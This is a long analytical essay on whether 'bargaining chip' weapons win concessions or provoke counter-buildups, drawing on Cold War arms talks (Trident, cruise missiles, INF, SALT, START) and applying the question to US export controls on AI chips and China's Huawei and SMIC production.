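Kissinger made threats of his own that October. According to the White House record in Scowcroft (1974), he told Brezhnev that without an agreement the United States would build much larger missiles, and probably more of them. Even as he made these threats, he expected the Soviet Union to increase its forces too, and neither country to end up decisively ahead.

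By the Vladivostok summit in November, the new Soviet submarines were called Typhoon. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the first day, Brezhnev recalled that discussions of the "Trident and Typhoon programs" had begun with a limit of three submarines for each country and moved to twelve. Twelve submarines with 24 missiles each would have carried 288. Dobrynin said the latest proposal was for ten submarines, or 240 missiles. Later that day Kissinger asked about the limit on Trident launchers, and Gromyko prompted Brezhnev to let each country divide its total among submarines and land-based missiles as it liked. The Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still has an article on launchers for new types of submarine, but the treaty that the two governments signed in 1979 had no special limit on them.

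Soviet leaders presented Typhoon to Washington as the counterpart of Trident and offered to forgo new submarines if the United States did the same. Brezhnev repeated this account at a Communist Party congress in February 1981, saying that Moscow had proposed banning both systems, that Washington had refused, and that each country now had one.

It is less certain that Trident caused Typhoon. Russian naval histories date the order for the design to December 1972, about a year after the Nixon administration decided to speed up Trident, so the timing fits. But when Brezhnev warned Kissinger in 1974 that the Soviet Union would "have to" build new submarines, Soviet designers had already been at work for more than a year. The Soviet navy had also acquired long-range missiles before the first Trident missiles entered service in 1979. Laird told Nixon in the taped conversation that a Soviet submarine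 was already afloat with 12 missiles that could fly more than 3,000 miles.

The two navies also wanted long-range missiles for different reasons. American planners wanted more ocean for their submarines to hide in, while Soviet planners, by Huisken's account, wanted to keep theirs near home, where other ships could protect them. Typhoon suited the Soviet purpose because it could operate under the Arctic ice. Trident probably made Typhoon easier to approve, and it gave Brezhnev something to seek in exchange for Typhoon, but the Soviet navy would likely have wanted a new submarine anyway.

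Brezhnev's offer was also less balanced than it sounded. The American submarines dated from the 1960s, while the Soviet Union was still adding modern ones under the 1972 agreement. If neither country had commissioned a new type, the American fleet would have aged first. Washington had a sound military reason to refuse, but because it never explored the offer, nobody knows whether Moscow would have given up Typhoon. The first Trident submarine, the *Ohio*, entered service in November 1981, and the first Typhoon followed about a month later. The Soviet Union built six Typhoons, and the United States built 18 Ohio-class submarines.

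The B-1 bomber gives a rough idea of what a government can expect if it abandons a leverage weapon without a trade. President Carter cancelled it in 1977 and asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union kept developing its own bomber, the Tu-160, during the more than four years before President Reagan decided to revive the B-1, and first flew it a few months later, in December 1981. This weakens the case that the Tu-160 was only a reaction to the B-1, although Soviet planners had little reason to relax in those years, because Carter had decided to put long-range cruise missiles on the old B-52s instead.

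### The long-range cruise missile

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead. Germany had used a simple one in the Second World War, but the version American engineers designed in the 1970s was much harder to stop. By Huisken's account, it flew at about 530 miles an hour, could stay below 200 feet, and looked about as large on radar as a seagull. It periodically measured the height of the ground, compared the readings with a map in its computer, and corrected its course. It was expected to come within 100 to 300 feet of its target, and in tests it flew more than 2,000 miles.

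Laird and Foster, his research director, launched the cruise missile programme in June 1972, within a month of the signing of SALT I. Huisken found that neither had a convincing military reason for it. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its buildup, and Foster worried that Soviet air defences might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads. There was also a clear bargaining motive. The Soviet navy already had cruise missiles, and early in SALT I Soviet negotiators had apparently refused to include them. American officials concluded that Moscow would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable. Historians usually credit Kissinger with pressing the Pentagon in 1973 to keep the programme going as a bargaining chip for SALT II, when few officers cared much about it.

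Yet for two years nobody tried to trade the cruise missile. As far as Huisken could tell, it did not come up again in the talks until October 1974. The Defense Department's history names three major programmes that the Pentagon was developing in 1973 and could use as leverage, and they are the B-1, Trident and a new Minuteman warhead, not the cruise missile. Moscow also seemed to pay it little attention. The first Soviet reaction that Huisken found was a May 1974 article in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the armed forces' newspaper, which concluded that the American plans were "by no means just talk".

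Huisken tentatively suggests that Soviet leaders at first saw the cruise missile as a bargaining chip and refused to respond, then began to worry as it won support in the United States. If he is right, growing American support made the missile more valuable in a trade but also made the Americans less willing to trade it.

In October 1974 Kissinger offered to limit the missiles that American bombers carried if the Soviet Union would limit its heaviest ICBMs. Soviet negotiators became more flexible that month, and at Vladivostok they stopped demanding compensation for American aircraft in Europe and for the British and French nuclear forces. Cruise missiles may have contributed to this shift, but Huisken calls any explanation speculative and notes that others attributed it to Soviet fear that deadlock would wreck the improvement in relations.

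The two governments agreed at Vladivostok that bomber-launched missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres would count towards each country's total, but they later disagreed about which missiles this covered. The Americans said that the rule covered only ballistic missiles. Huisken sides with the Soviet Union, because the only long-range missile that the United States was developing for its bombers was a cruise missile. According to the State Department's record of the first day, Brezhnev insisted that every missile on an aircraft should count, while Ford insisted that bombers should be free to carry anything. Brezhnev suggested leaving the subject for another time. The dispute soured the talks, and Huisken believes that it helped delay SALT II long enough for the American armed services to grow attached to the cruise missile.

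In December 1974 a Pentagon review considered cancelling the Air Force's short-range cruise missile and using an air-launched version of the Navy's longer-range one. Officials kept both, chiefly because the missiles had to fit different spaces, but also because they thought two visible programmes would be more useful in SALT. The desire for a better bargaining chip helped keep alive a second programme with its own contractors and supporters. European allies became interested from 1975, since a ground-launched version might offset the Soviet missiles aimed at them.

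In early 1976 Kissinger sent home a draft agreement that would have banned the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile from submarines and limited it on surface ships to ten cruisers with ten missiles each. In return the Soviet Union would temporarily have reduced the total weight of warheads that its missiles could carry. Ford was facing a strong challenge from Reagan for the Republican nomination and badly wanted an agreement. Admiral James Holloway, the head of the Navy, stood in for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when the National Security Council met, and recalled that every other member who voted was in favour. He told Ford that the missile's potential for the Navy was "virtually unlimited" and reminded him that the Senate would ask for each chief's opinion before ratifying a treaty. That afternoon he reported that the chiefs were unanimously opposed, and Ford dropped the deal.

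Holloway wrote this account many years later, and it flatters him. It also mistakenly describes Kissinger as still national security adviser, a post Kissinger gave up in November 1975. But it fits what Huisken wrote in 1980, that growing enthusiasm for the missile left American negotiators with less and less freedom to limit it. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so officers who have come to want a weapon can often stop a president from trading it.

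Supporters of the missile also argued that it would cost the Soviet Union far more to stop than it cost the United States to build. Huisken collected the American estimates of what a serious Soviet defence would need:

| Soviet defence | Number needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries of the SA-10 anti-aircraft missile | 500–1,000 | about $30 billion |
| Radar aircraft able to see low-flying targets | 50–100 | $5–10 billion |
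| Fighters with similar radars | more than 1,000 | at least $25 billion |

This comes to $6–7 billion a year over ten years. Other estimates were much lower. Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2010), put the whole cost at $10–15 billion in 1977. Huisken thought the official figures were too high because they included defences that the Soviet Union would have bought anyway. American sources agreed, for example, that the Soviet Union had developed the SA-10 in response to the B-1. He granted that the cruise missile made the problem harder, but Soviet air defence had been preparing for low-flying bombers since the late 1950s.

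As well as building defences, the Soviet Union developed its own cruise missiles. In February 1979 American officials revealed that it had been testing a new one, launched from a Backfire bomber, over distances of about 750 miles. Huisken inferred that Soviet leaders had committed themselves to the programme in 1975 or 1976, and later Russian accounts support him. In these accounts, a design bureau proposed a small, low-flying missile in the early 1970s but found little official interest. The government approved it in December 1976, when the American programme was already well known. The missile entered service on bombers around the end of 1983, and the navy soon received a similar one for its submarines.

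The Soviet Union had built larger, higher-flying cruise missiles since the 1950s, and its engineers thought of the new kind on their own. But the American programme apparently persuaded their superiors to pay for it. Evangelista thought most new Soviet weapons began this way. Huisken, writing before the Soviet missiles entered service, expected Moscow to want them partly for prestige, as it had wanted MIRVs.

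The arms talks gave Soviet leaders another reason to arm bombers with cruise missiles. In 1977, negotiators proposed limiting each country to a combined total of 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of these could be ballistic missiles, so only bombers could fill the other 120 places. Huisken thought this made it almost certain that the Soviet Union would modernise its bombers and equip them with cruise missiles. A two-year protocol to the SALT II treaty would have limited the range of ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles to 600 kilometres, but the US Senate never ratified the treaty.

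American officials readily admitted that the Soviet Union would probably develop its own cruise missiles, but they seem to have given little thought to a world in which both countries had them. The government had been cutting air defences because Soviet bombers posed so little threat, and many Americans lived in coastal cities within easy reach of missiles launched from submarines. Yet Huisken found no sign that the state of those defences played any part in the debate until late 1978. As with MIRVs, the United States had a lead of several years before the Soviet Union had the same weapon.

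### The American missiles in Europe

The 1979 NATO plan called for 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, the land version of Tomahawk, and 108 Pershing IIs. They were meant to offset the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads. Huisken reported about 140 SS-20 launchers in service by the end of that year. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Moscow refused. The following summer Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise that would have allowed each country 75 launchers in Europe and no Pershing IIs, but both governments rejected it. In November 1983, the day after Soviet negotiators walked out over the arrival of the American missiles, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that the Soviet Union would resume deploying SS-20s in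 its European territory, station shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and put more weapons at sea within reach of the United States. The Soviet army already had missiles of the type sent to East Germany and Czechoslovakia, so the American deployment mainly changed where they were based, but for West Germans within their range this was still a counter-buildup.

Four years later the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States to destroy 846. The Soviet total included the missiles Moscow had moved into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, every SS-20, and 80 ground-launched cruise missiles it had built but never deployed. At the end of 1984 the American missiles seemed to have provoked a Soviet buildup, and by 1988 they could be seen as a successful bargaining chip. Both judgments can be true, because the Soviet Union built up first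 and conceded afterwards. The terms Gorbachev accepted in 1987 were close to those Moscow had refused in 1981, which is good evidence that the deployed missiles gave the United States some leverage. But, as Woolf noted, Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime. The buildup of 1983 and 1984 may even have made agreement easier, since it gave him extra missiles to give up. The treaty covered only land-based weapons, so both countries kept the air- and sea-launched cruise missiles they had developed since 1972.

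## When does an adversary trade instead of building?

Americans tended to explain Soviet responses to U.S. weapons by what they already thought of Soviet leaders. Those who thought the leaders were aggressive expected them to concede only to strength, while those who thought they were frightened expected pressure to make them build more weapons. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, spent much of the 1970s working out what each camp assumed.

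### Two models of what a threat does

In Jervis's spiral model, a government threatens another country, expecting it to behave better, but the other country becomes frightened and behaves worse. The first government decides its threat was too mild and makes a stronger one, so two countries with only minor differences can end up close to war. In his deterrence model, a government makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the other country sees them as weakness and demands more. When the first government finally refuses, the other does not believe it and goes too far. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching memo on Jervis's 1976 book, governments misread each other in both models, but in opposite ways.

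The deterrence model gives a reason to favour leverage weapons, while the spiral model predicts a counter-buildup. Jervis wrote in *War and Misperception* (1988) that the quarrel between the models' supporters was really about what a particular adversary wanted. A threat may stop a government that means to expand but provoke one that is afraid.

According to the memo, threatening an aggressive government is riskier when it doesn't see itself as aggressive, because it then sees no excuse for the threat. It also matters whether a concession would make the next demand easier to enforce. Soviet leaders could worry about this as much as American ones. If they gave way under pressure once, Washington might conclude that pressure worked and ask for more, so they could lose more than the weapons the concession covered.

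Jervis thought governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. They know their own intentions are peaceful and assume others know it too. He quoted Richard Perle, who worked for a senator in 1974 and later became an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan. Describing the senator's views, Perle said that if Americans were in doubt about Soviet intentions, they should build up their arms, because if the Soviet Union turned out to be peaceful they would only have wasted some money. This reasoning leaves out the weapons that a peaceful but nervous Soviet government would build in response.

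The spiral model is easy to misuse, however. Tension between the United States and Japan rose steadily through the 1930s, but Jervis did not count this as a spiral. Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States to prevent it, so each new threat mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Since governments often cannot tell which situation they are in, he wanted policies that combined threats with reassurance and would not fail disastrously if governments had guessed wrong. NATO's 1979 decision is a fair example.

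### Why governments that want limits still build

A government can also arm without misreading anyone. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that because no authority above governments can enforce their agreements, much of what a country does to make itself safer makes other countries less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, for example, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast, trade or colonies.

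Suppose two governments can each either hold back or arm. There are four possible outcomes: both hold back, both arm, only the first arms, or only the second arms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. In the Stag Hunt, each likes mutual restraint most and arms only because it fears that the other will. Governments do not always consider all four outcomes. A British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

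Jervis thought the main cause of the security dilemma was the fear of holding back while the other side arms. A country that could survive being cheated can wait and see, so it needs fewer weapons and alarms its neighbours less. Arms control is therefore easier when both sides have weapons that would survive an attack. It is also easier if inspectors can give early warning of cheating, or if the two sides divide a large bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats.

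He also explained that a leverage weapon, which is meant to make deadlock more painful for an adversary, fails if the adversary would still rather have a deadlock than give way. In the long run, the adversary is also likely to conclude that the government threatening it is aggressive. The weapon's owner then does better to make agreement more attractive, by offering more or by making the adversary feel safer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts even hoped that the Soviet Union would put its missiles in stronger silos, because they thought both countries would be better off.

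Whether an adversary prefers deadlock depends largely on how hard it would be to live with the weapon or defeat it. Jervis asked a similar question about military forces in general: how much must a country spend to offset each dollar its rival spends?

### What a leverage weapon is worth

An adversary will give up no more in a trade to remove a leverage weapon than it would lose through its least burdensome response. Suppose a new American weapon would do the Soviet Union 10 units of harm if Moscow did not respond. The units measure anything Soviet leaders care about, including money and safety. Moscow could match the weapon at a loss of 6 units, which would still leave it slightly worse off than before. The Americans offer to cancel the weapon in return for a concession that Moscow values at 5 units.

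| Soviet choice | Cost of acting | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the weapon | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Match it | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Concede | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Offset it, if a way exists | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If Moscow has no way to offset the weapon, it should concede, because it would lose 5 by conceding and 7 by matching the weapon. The weapon would do 10 units of harm if Moscow did not respond, but Washington can trade it for a concession of at most 7, because Moscow would match the weapon rather than give up more. If Soviet engineers find an offset that costs 2 and leaves a loss of 2, Moscow's total loss is 4, so it builds the offset instead of conceding 5. The same weapon is now worth at most 4 in a trade, though Washington could still get a concession of 3.

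Cooper compares arms talks to selling a house, where the price depends on whether buyers or sellers have the upper hand. The comparison is good, but a buyer who thinks the price is too high may build a house instead. Woolf similarly says that a weaker country usually has ways to improve its position besides arms control.

So far the example assumes that Moscow is certain of two things: the Americans will field the weapon if it refuses, and they will cancel it if it agrees. Let p be the chance that they field the weapon after a refusal, and r the chance that they field it even after a concession. Let L be the cost of the cheapest answer and K the cost of the concession. If Moscow can wait to see what happens before it starts to build, refusing costs it pL on average and conceding costs it K + rL. It should concede only if:

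K < (p − r)L

Suppose Moscow would lose K = 5 by making the concession and L = 7 by facing the weapon. It will then concede only if the chance of facing the weapon after refusing (p) exceeds the chance after agreeing (r) by more than 5/7, or about 71 percentage points. If Moscow puts those chances at 90 percent and 10 percent, it concedes. If it puts them at 60 percent and 10 percent, it refuses. An unpopular weapon such as Safeguard has a low p, because Congress may cancel it even if Moscow concedes nothing. A weapon its owner badly wants, such as SDI, has a high r, because the owner may keep it whatever Moscow offers. To get much for a weapon, the owner has to keep p high and r low.

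The adversary also has less reason to trade as its own buildup proceeds, because money it has already spent no longer counts in its decision. Suppose Moscow starts to match the American weapon and spends 1 unit a year for six years. After one year, finishing the job would cost 5 more and leave a loss of 1, so cancelling the American weapon is worth 6 to Moscow. After two years it is worth 5, the same as the concession, and after that Moscow has no reason to agree to the original terms. Once the buildup is finished, cancelling the American weapon is worth only the remaining loss of 1. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position with MIRVs by 1973.

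A trade may still be possible after Moscow builds its own weapon, but on different terms. If upkeep would cost Moscow another 3, scrapping both countries' weapons would be worth 4 to it, the 3 it saves plus the 1 unit of harm it no longer suffers. The Americans would now gain too, because the trade would remove a weapon that threatens them. But both countries would have paid for weapons they then destroy. This resembles the INF Treaty, in which each country gave up missiles it had already built.

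Leaders may also count costs differently from the country as a whole. If a powerful ministry wants the new contracts and its support is worth 3 to the leadership, matching the weapon costs the leadership 3 rather than 6. The total falls to 4, and the Soviet Union builds even though conceding would have cost the country less.

These numbers are invented, and no government could have calculated the real ones with any confidence. Even among American estimates for a Soviet defence against cruise missiles, the highest was several times the lowest. Officials who want a weapon have a reason to choose the high figure, and so to expect more from a trade than the adversary will concede.

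### Reducing dependence in advance

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) studies the same problem with trade in place of weapons. It models a dominant power that can threaten to cut off goods or services that other countries need. Part of this power comes from the gains from trade, because suppliers that specialise and grow large become cheaper and better, which makes the alternatives poor substitutes.

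In this theory, the target government acts before it is threatened, using what the economists call "anti-coercion policy" to shape its economy so that a threat will do less harm. Suppose that losing a foreign supplier would cost a country 10, and that spending 3 to develop other sources would reduce the loss to 4. The investment lowers the most that the dominant power could demand in concessions from almost 10 to 4. The country then loses at most 7 in all, including the investment, so it is better off investing even though nobody has threatened it yet. Jervis noticed something similar in 1978, when he wrote that governments may resist closer economic ties because they see that the ties give others a hold over them.

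A country can get most of the protection of self-sufficiency by diversifying partially. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant power's leverage rises disproportionately as it comes close to controlling the whole supply of something. For example, consider a standard model in which buyers can only imperfectly replace a lost supplier, with an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily they switch) of two. Losing a supplier with a share s of purchases raises the effective price to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. That is 20 times the old price if the share is 95 percent, five times if it is 80 percent, and twice if it is 50 percent. Cutting the share from 95 to 80 percent therefore protects the country far more than cutting it from 80 to 50 percent.

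Such investments make a country safer by reducing its dependence, but when many countries make them without coordinating, they break up world trade more than necessary and all lose some of the benefits of specialisation. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power of this kind rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing.

A threat to cut off supplies differs from the Cold War cases because the target benefits from what it might lose. The Soviet Union would have been glad if a leverage weapon had never existed, but a country threatened with the loss of a supplier has a reason to keep buying while it prepares to do without. The threat may also depend on private companies. In a later paper, Clayton and colleagues distinguish between pressing firms and pressing governments, using exports of advanced lithography tools (machines that print circuits on silicon)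 to China as an example. A government that relies on foreign firms to carry out its threat has to make those firms comply as well as frighten the target.

The theory is also rather discouraging about when leverage is worth using. Economic pressure works best on a country that did not expect it, but using it leads that country, and others watching, to expect it again.

### What comparisons of the arms talks add

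Political scientists have tried to learn which bargaining strategies worked by comparing one weapon with another. In Weber (2014), *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control*, first published in 1991, Steve Weber compared ABMs, MIRVs and anti-satellite weapons to explain why two such hostile governments had managed to limit some of their most important weapons. His approach came from Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who had invited experts to submit computer programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other many times. The winner was tit for tat, a very simple program that cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move.

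Weber found that governments used several strategies resembling tit for tat, but that only those close to what he called "enhanced contingent restraint" had promoted cooperation. Roughly, a government using that strategy holds back a weapon it could build and keeps holding back as long as the other side does. With a bargaining chip, the owner instead starts to build and offers to stop. If Weber is right, the usual argument for leverage weapons is wrong to put building before restraint.

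Three cases are not many, though, and two of them can be read in more than one way. American governments put off deploying an ABM system for years, and Moscow agreed to limits only after they began to build one, so the ABM Treaty can support an argument for either restraint or leverage. The history of anti-satellite weapons is just as mixed. In December 1985, three months after an American F-15 destroyed a satellite, Congress barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union kept to its own testing moratorium. This looks like contingent restraint, and it held, but the Soviet leadership had already approved Kontakt by then.

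The American arms control official Robert Einhorn wrote directly about leverage in *Negotiating from strength* (1985). He wrote it two years before the INF Treaty, so it could not cover that treaty or the two treaties on long-range missiles that followed.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 halved the number of warheads on the Soviet Union's heavy SS-18 missiles. This had been a main American aim, and the Reagan administration had told Congress that the MX missile would help achieve it. Cooper thinks the MX did help, as did Midgetman, a small mobile ICBM that the United States cancelled before deployment. He reports that the chief Soviet negotiator privately admitted that worries about the economy had added to American leverage. Woolf points out that the talks made no progress while American military budgets were rising. The talks took nine years, longer than SALT I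 or the INF talks, partly because the negotiators had to agree on how to count the new American weapons.

START II, which followed in January 1993, is the clearest case of a trade under pressure. Russia agreed to scrap all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including every SS-18, and the United States agreed to give up the MX. The negotiations took less than a year. Russia could not afford to maintain the forces it had inherited, so refusing would have cost it more than conceding. But a country that concedes because it is weak may reverse the concession when it recovers. The treaty never took effect. Russia withdrew in 2002, after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and it kept its SS-18s and began to develop a new ten-warhead missile to replace them.

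A treaty also needs support in the country that owns the weapon. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for wanting limits: to disarm, to make the balance more stable, and to gain an advantage over the rival. It argues that successful agreements have served several of these purposes at once, with the ABM Treaty as its main example. A president who can offer something to people who want limits for each of these reasons is more likely to get a bargain through the Senate, so a foreign government has more reason to believe his offer.

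### Five conditions, and the cases against them

The worked example and the studies suggest five things to check when a government hopes to trade a leverage weapon.

- **A cheap answer.** If the adversary can match or offset the weapon for less than the concession would cost, it will build.
- **A believable offer.** The adversary must expect the weapon if it refuses, and expect to be rid of it if it agrees.
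- **Something comparable to give.** The adversary needs a weapon or programme of roughly equal value, or it will have to accept an unequal bargain. South Asian Voices notes that Moscow was at first reluctant to enter SALT because it feared that it was behind. A Chinese spokesman quoted by Cooper gave a similar reason in 2023 for refusing nuclear talks with the United States.
- **Time.** The two sides must agree before the adversary has paid for most of its answer.
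- **Interests that gain from building.** Ministries, armed services and factories on the adversary's side may want the answer for their own reasons.

The table rates eight American weapons on these conditions from the Soviet point of view. The ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Weapon | Cheap answer? | Believable offer? | Something comparable to give? | Time left? | Soviet interests in building | Outcome |
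|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, 1969–72 | Yes, more warheads | Yes | Yes, its own ABMs | Yes | Unclear | Traded |
| MIRVs, 1969–70 | Partly, its own MIRVs | No | Partly, untested MIRVs | Little | Strong | Matched |
| Trident, 1973–74 | No | No | Yes, Typhoon | Yes | Probably strong | Matched |
| Cruise missile, 1974–76 | Partly, its own missile | Briefly | Yes, heavy missiles | Yes | Weak at first | Matched, with some limits agreed |
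| F-15 anti-satellite weapon, 1983–85 | Yes, Kontakt | No | Yes, its existing system | Yes | Strong | Began to match |
| Missiles in Europe, 1981–87 | No | Yes | Yes, the SS-20 | Yes | Present, later overruled | Built up, then traded |
| SDI, 1985–87 | Yes, countermeasures | No | Yes, heavy missiles | Yes | Strong | Planned an offset, dropped its demands |
| MX, 1983–93 | Partly, mobile missiles | Only by 1992 | Yes, the SS-18 | Little | Weaker after 1991 | Traded in a treaty that never took effect |

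The outcomes best fit the explanation that an adversary trades when it gets a believable offer. Moscow had such an offer for Safeguard and for the missiles in Europe, the two weapons that the United States traded in treaties that took effect. Hindsight weakens the case that the offers were what mattered. They look believable now partly because the United States kept them, and Soviet leaders in 1970 or 1982 may have had more doubts.

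Safeguard also seems to be an exception to the rule about cheap answers, since the Soviet Union could have overwhelmed it with more warheads but chose to trade. The most likely explanation is that the freeze on offensive missiles was an even smaller burden for Moscow than building those warheads. But this means the case can't show how large a concession a leverage weapon can win when the adversary has a cheap answer.

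The cases provide little evidence about the other conditions. The Soviet Union nearly always had something comparable to give, so there is hardly any evidence of what happens when an adversary has nothing comparable to offer. Its ministries and design bureaus nearly always had something to gain from building, and they lost the argument over the SS-20 only under Gorbachev. Time was usually available, and where it was short, as with MIRVs, the offer was not believable either, so it is unclear which of the two explains the outcome. With the missiles in Europe, the effect of a believable offer cannot be separated from the effect of the change in Soviet leader.

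## Have export controls sped up China's own AI chip production?

Between 2022 and 2024 the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips three times without offering China any way to get them lifted. China was in much the same position as the Soviet Union had been with SDI, which Reagan refused to trade away. With no concession that would lift the controls, even an expensive counter-buildup could look worthwhile to China. Licences to sell AI chips became a subject of bargaining only in 2025.

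### What the rules denied China

The first rules came on 7 October 2022. According to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), an announcement by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or to supply equipment to factories there that made advanced chips. For processors, that meant any factory using modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. (These figures are names for generations of manufacturing, and a smaller one means more transistors in the same area.) Exporters could expect to be refused licences to supply Chinese-owned factories.

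The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, therefore sold versions with slower connections to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped counting connection speed and added a limit on performance density, the computing power per unit of chip area. It also began to require a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought the chips (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023).

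The third package, in December 2024, added controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data. Without HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting. The bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

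Officials justified all three packages mainly by China's military use of the technology, but they also wanted to stay ahead of China. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm, noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security explained its new approach by quoting Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) listed impairing the development of a homegrown Chinese chip industry as one of two primary objectives. A weapon built for leverage might still win a concession after it provokes a counter-buildup, but the export controls were meant to prevent the buildup itself, so provoking one would defeat one of their purposes.

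### What China was already doing

China's government was funding a domestic chip industry well before these rules. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for chip companies, which raised about 139 billion yuan (some $22 billion) in its first round. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from the following year, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and basic materials by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018.

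American restrictions also predate 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains that the first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies. The administration put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and a year later it barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured Huawei's best chips, from filling Huawei's orders. Huawei had to turn to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was already making some 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022.

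The answer therefore depends on when the comparison starts. By September 2022 China had a state fund, an AI chip designer and a factory able to make 7-nanometre chips, so the later rules can at most have sped up an effort already under way. But Huawei moved to SMIC because the United States had cut it off from TSMC, so if the comparison starts in 2018, much of that move should count as a reaction to US controls.

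### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei does not publish its production, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, put Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. It reached the second figure by working out how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support:

| Ascend chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
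|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The exact mix is uncertain. The total is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, though Huawei may have been too optimistic.

Engineers who took apart a 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found TSMC processors and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. So Huawei's 800,000 chips of 2025 relied heavily on foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled. In 2026, Chinese memory should go into about 990,000 chips, made up of the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI also expects the 950 line to depend much more heavily on SMIC for its processors. If that is right, China's ability to make AI chips by itself grew much faster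 than Huawei's total output, which did not quite double.

These chips are weak by Nvidia's standards. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI measures output as the number of H100s that would give the same computing power on paper. By that measure, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei under 4 percent of Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of the range. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

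The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits China's AI chip production. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

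SMIC's advanced production is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gave what it called a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips.) Tom's Hardware reported a plan to increase 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of the SemiAnalysis figure. SMIC's published quarterly results don't resolve the difference because they don't separate advanced chips from ordinary ones. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* gives record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with factories running at 97.3 percent of capacity and China providing 90.8 percent of sales.

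Nor is there a reliable public figure for SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Tom's Hardware says that its 7-nanometre process gives substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC's equivalent. A common approximation shows why this matters so much for AI chips, which are unusually large:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the piece of silicon and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory has 0.3 defects per square centimetre. About 14 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two processors in the 910C, would then work. At 400 square millimetres, the size in the 950, the yield would be about 30 percent. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yields would be 51 and 67 percent. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size for its higher yield.

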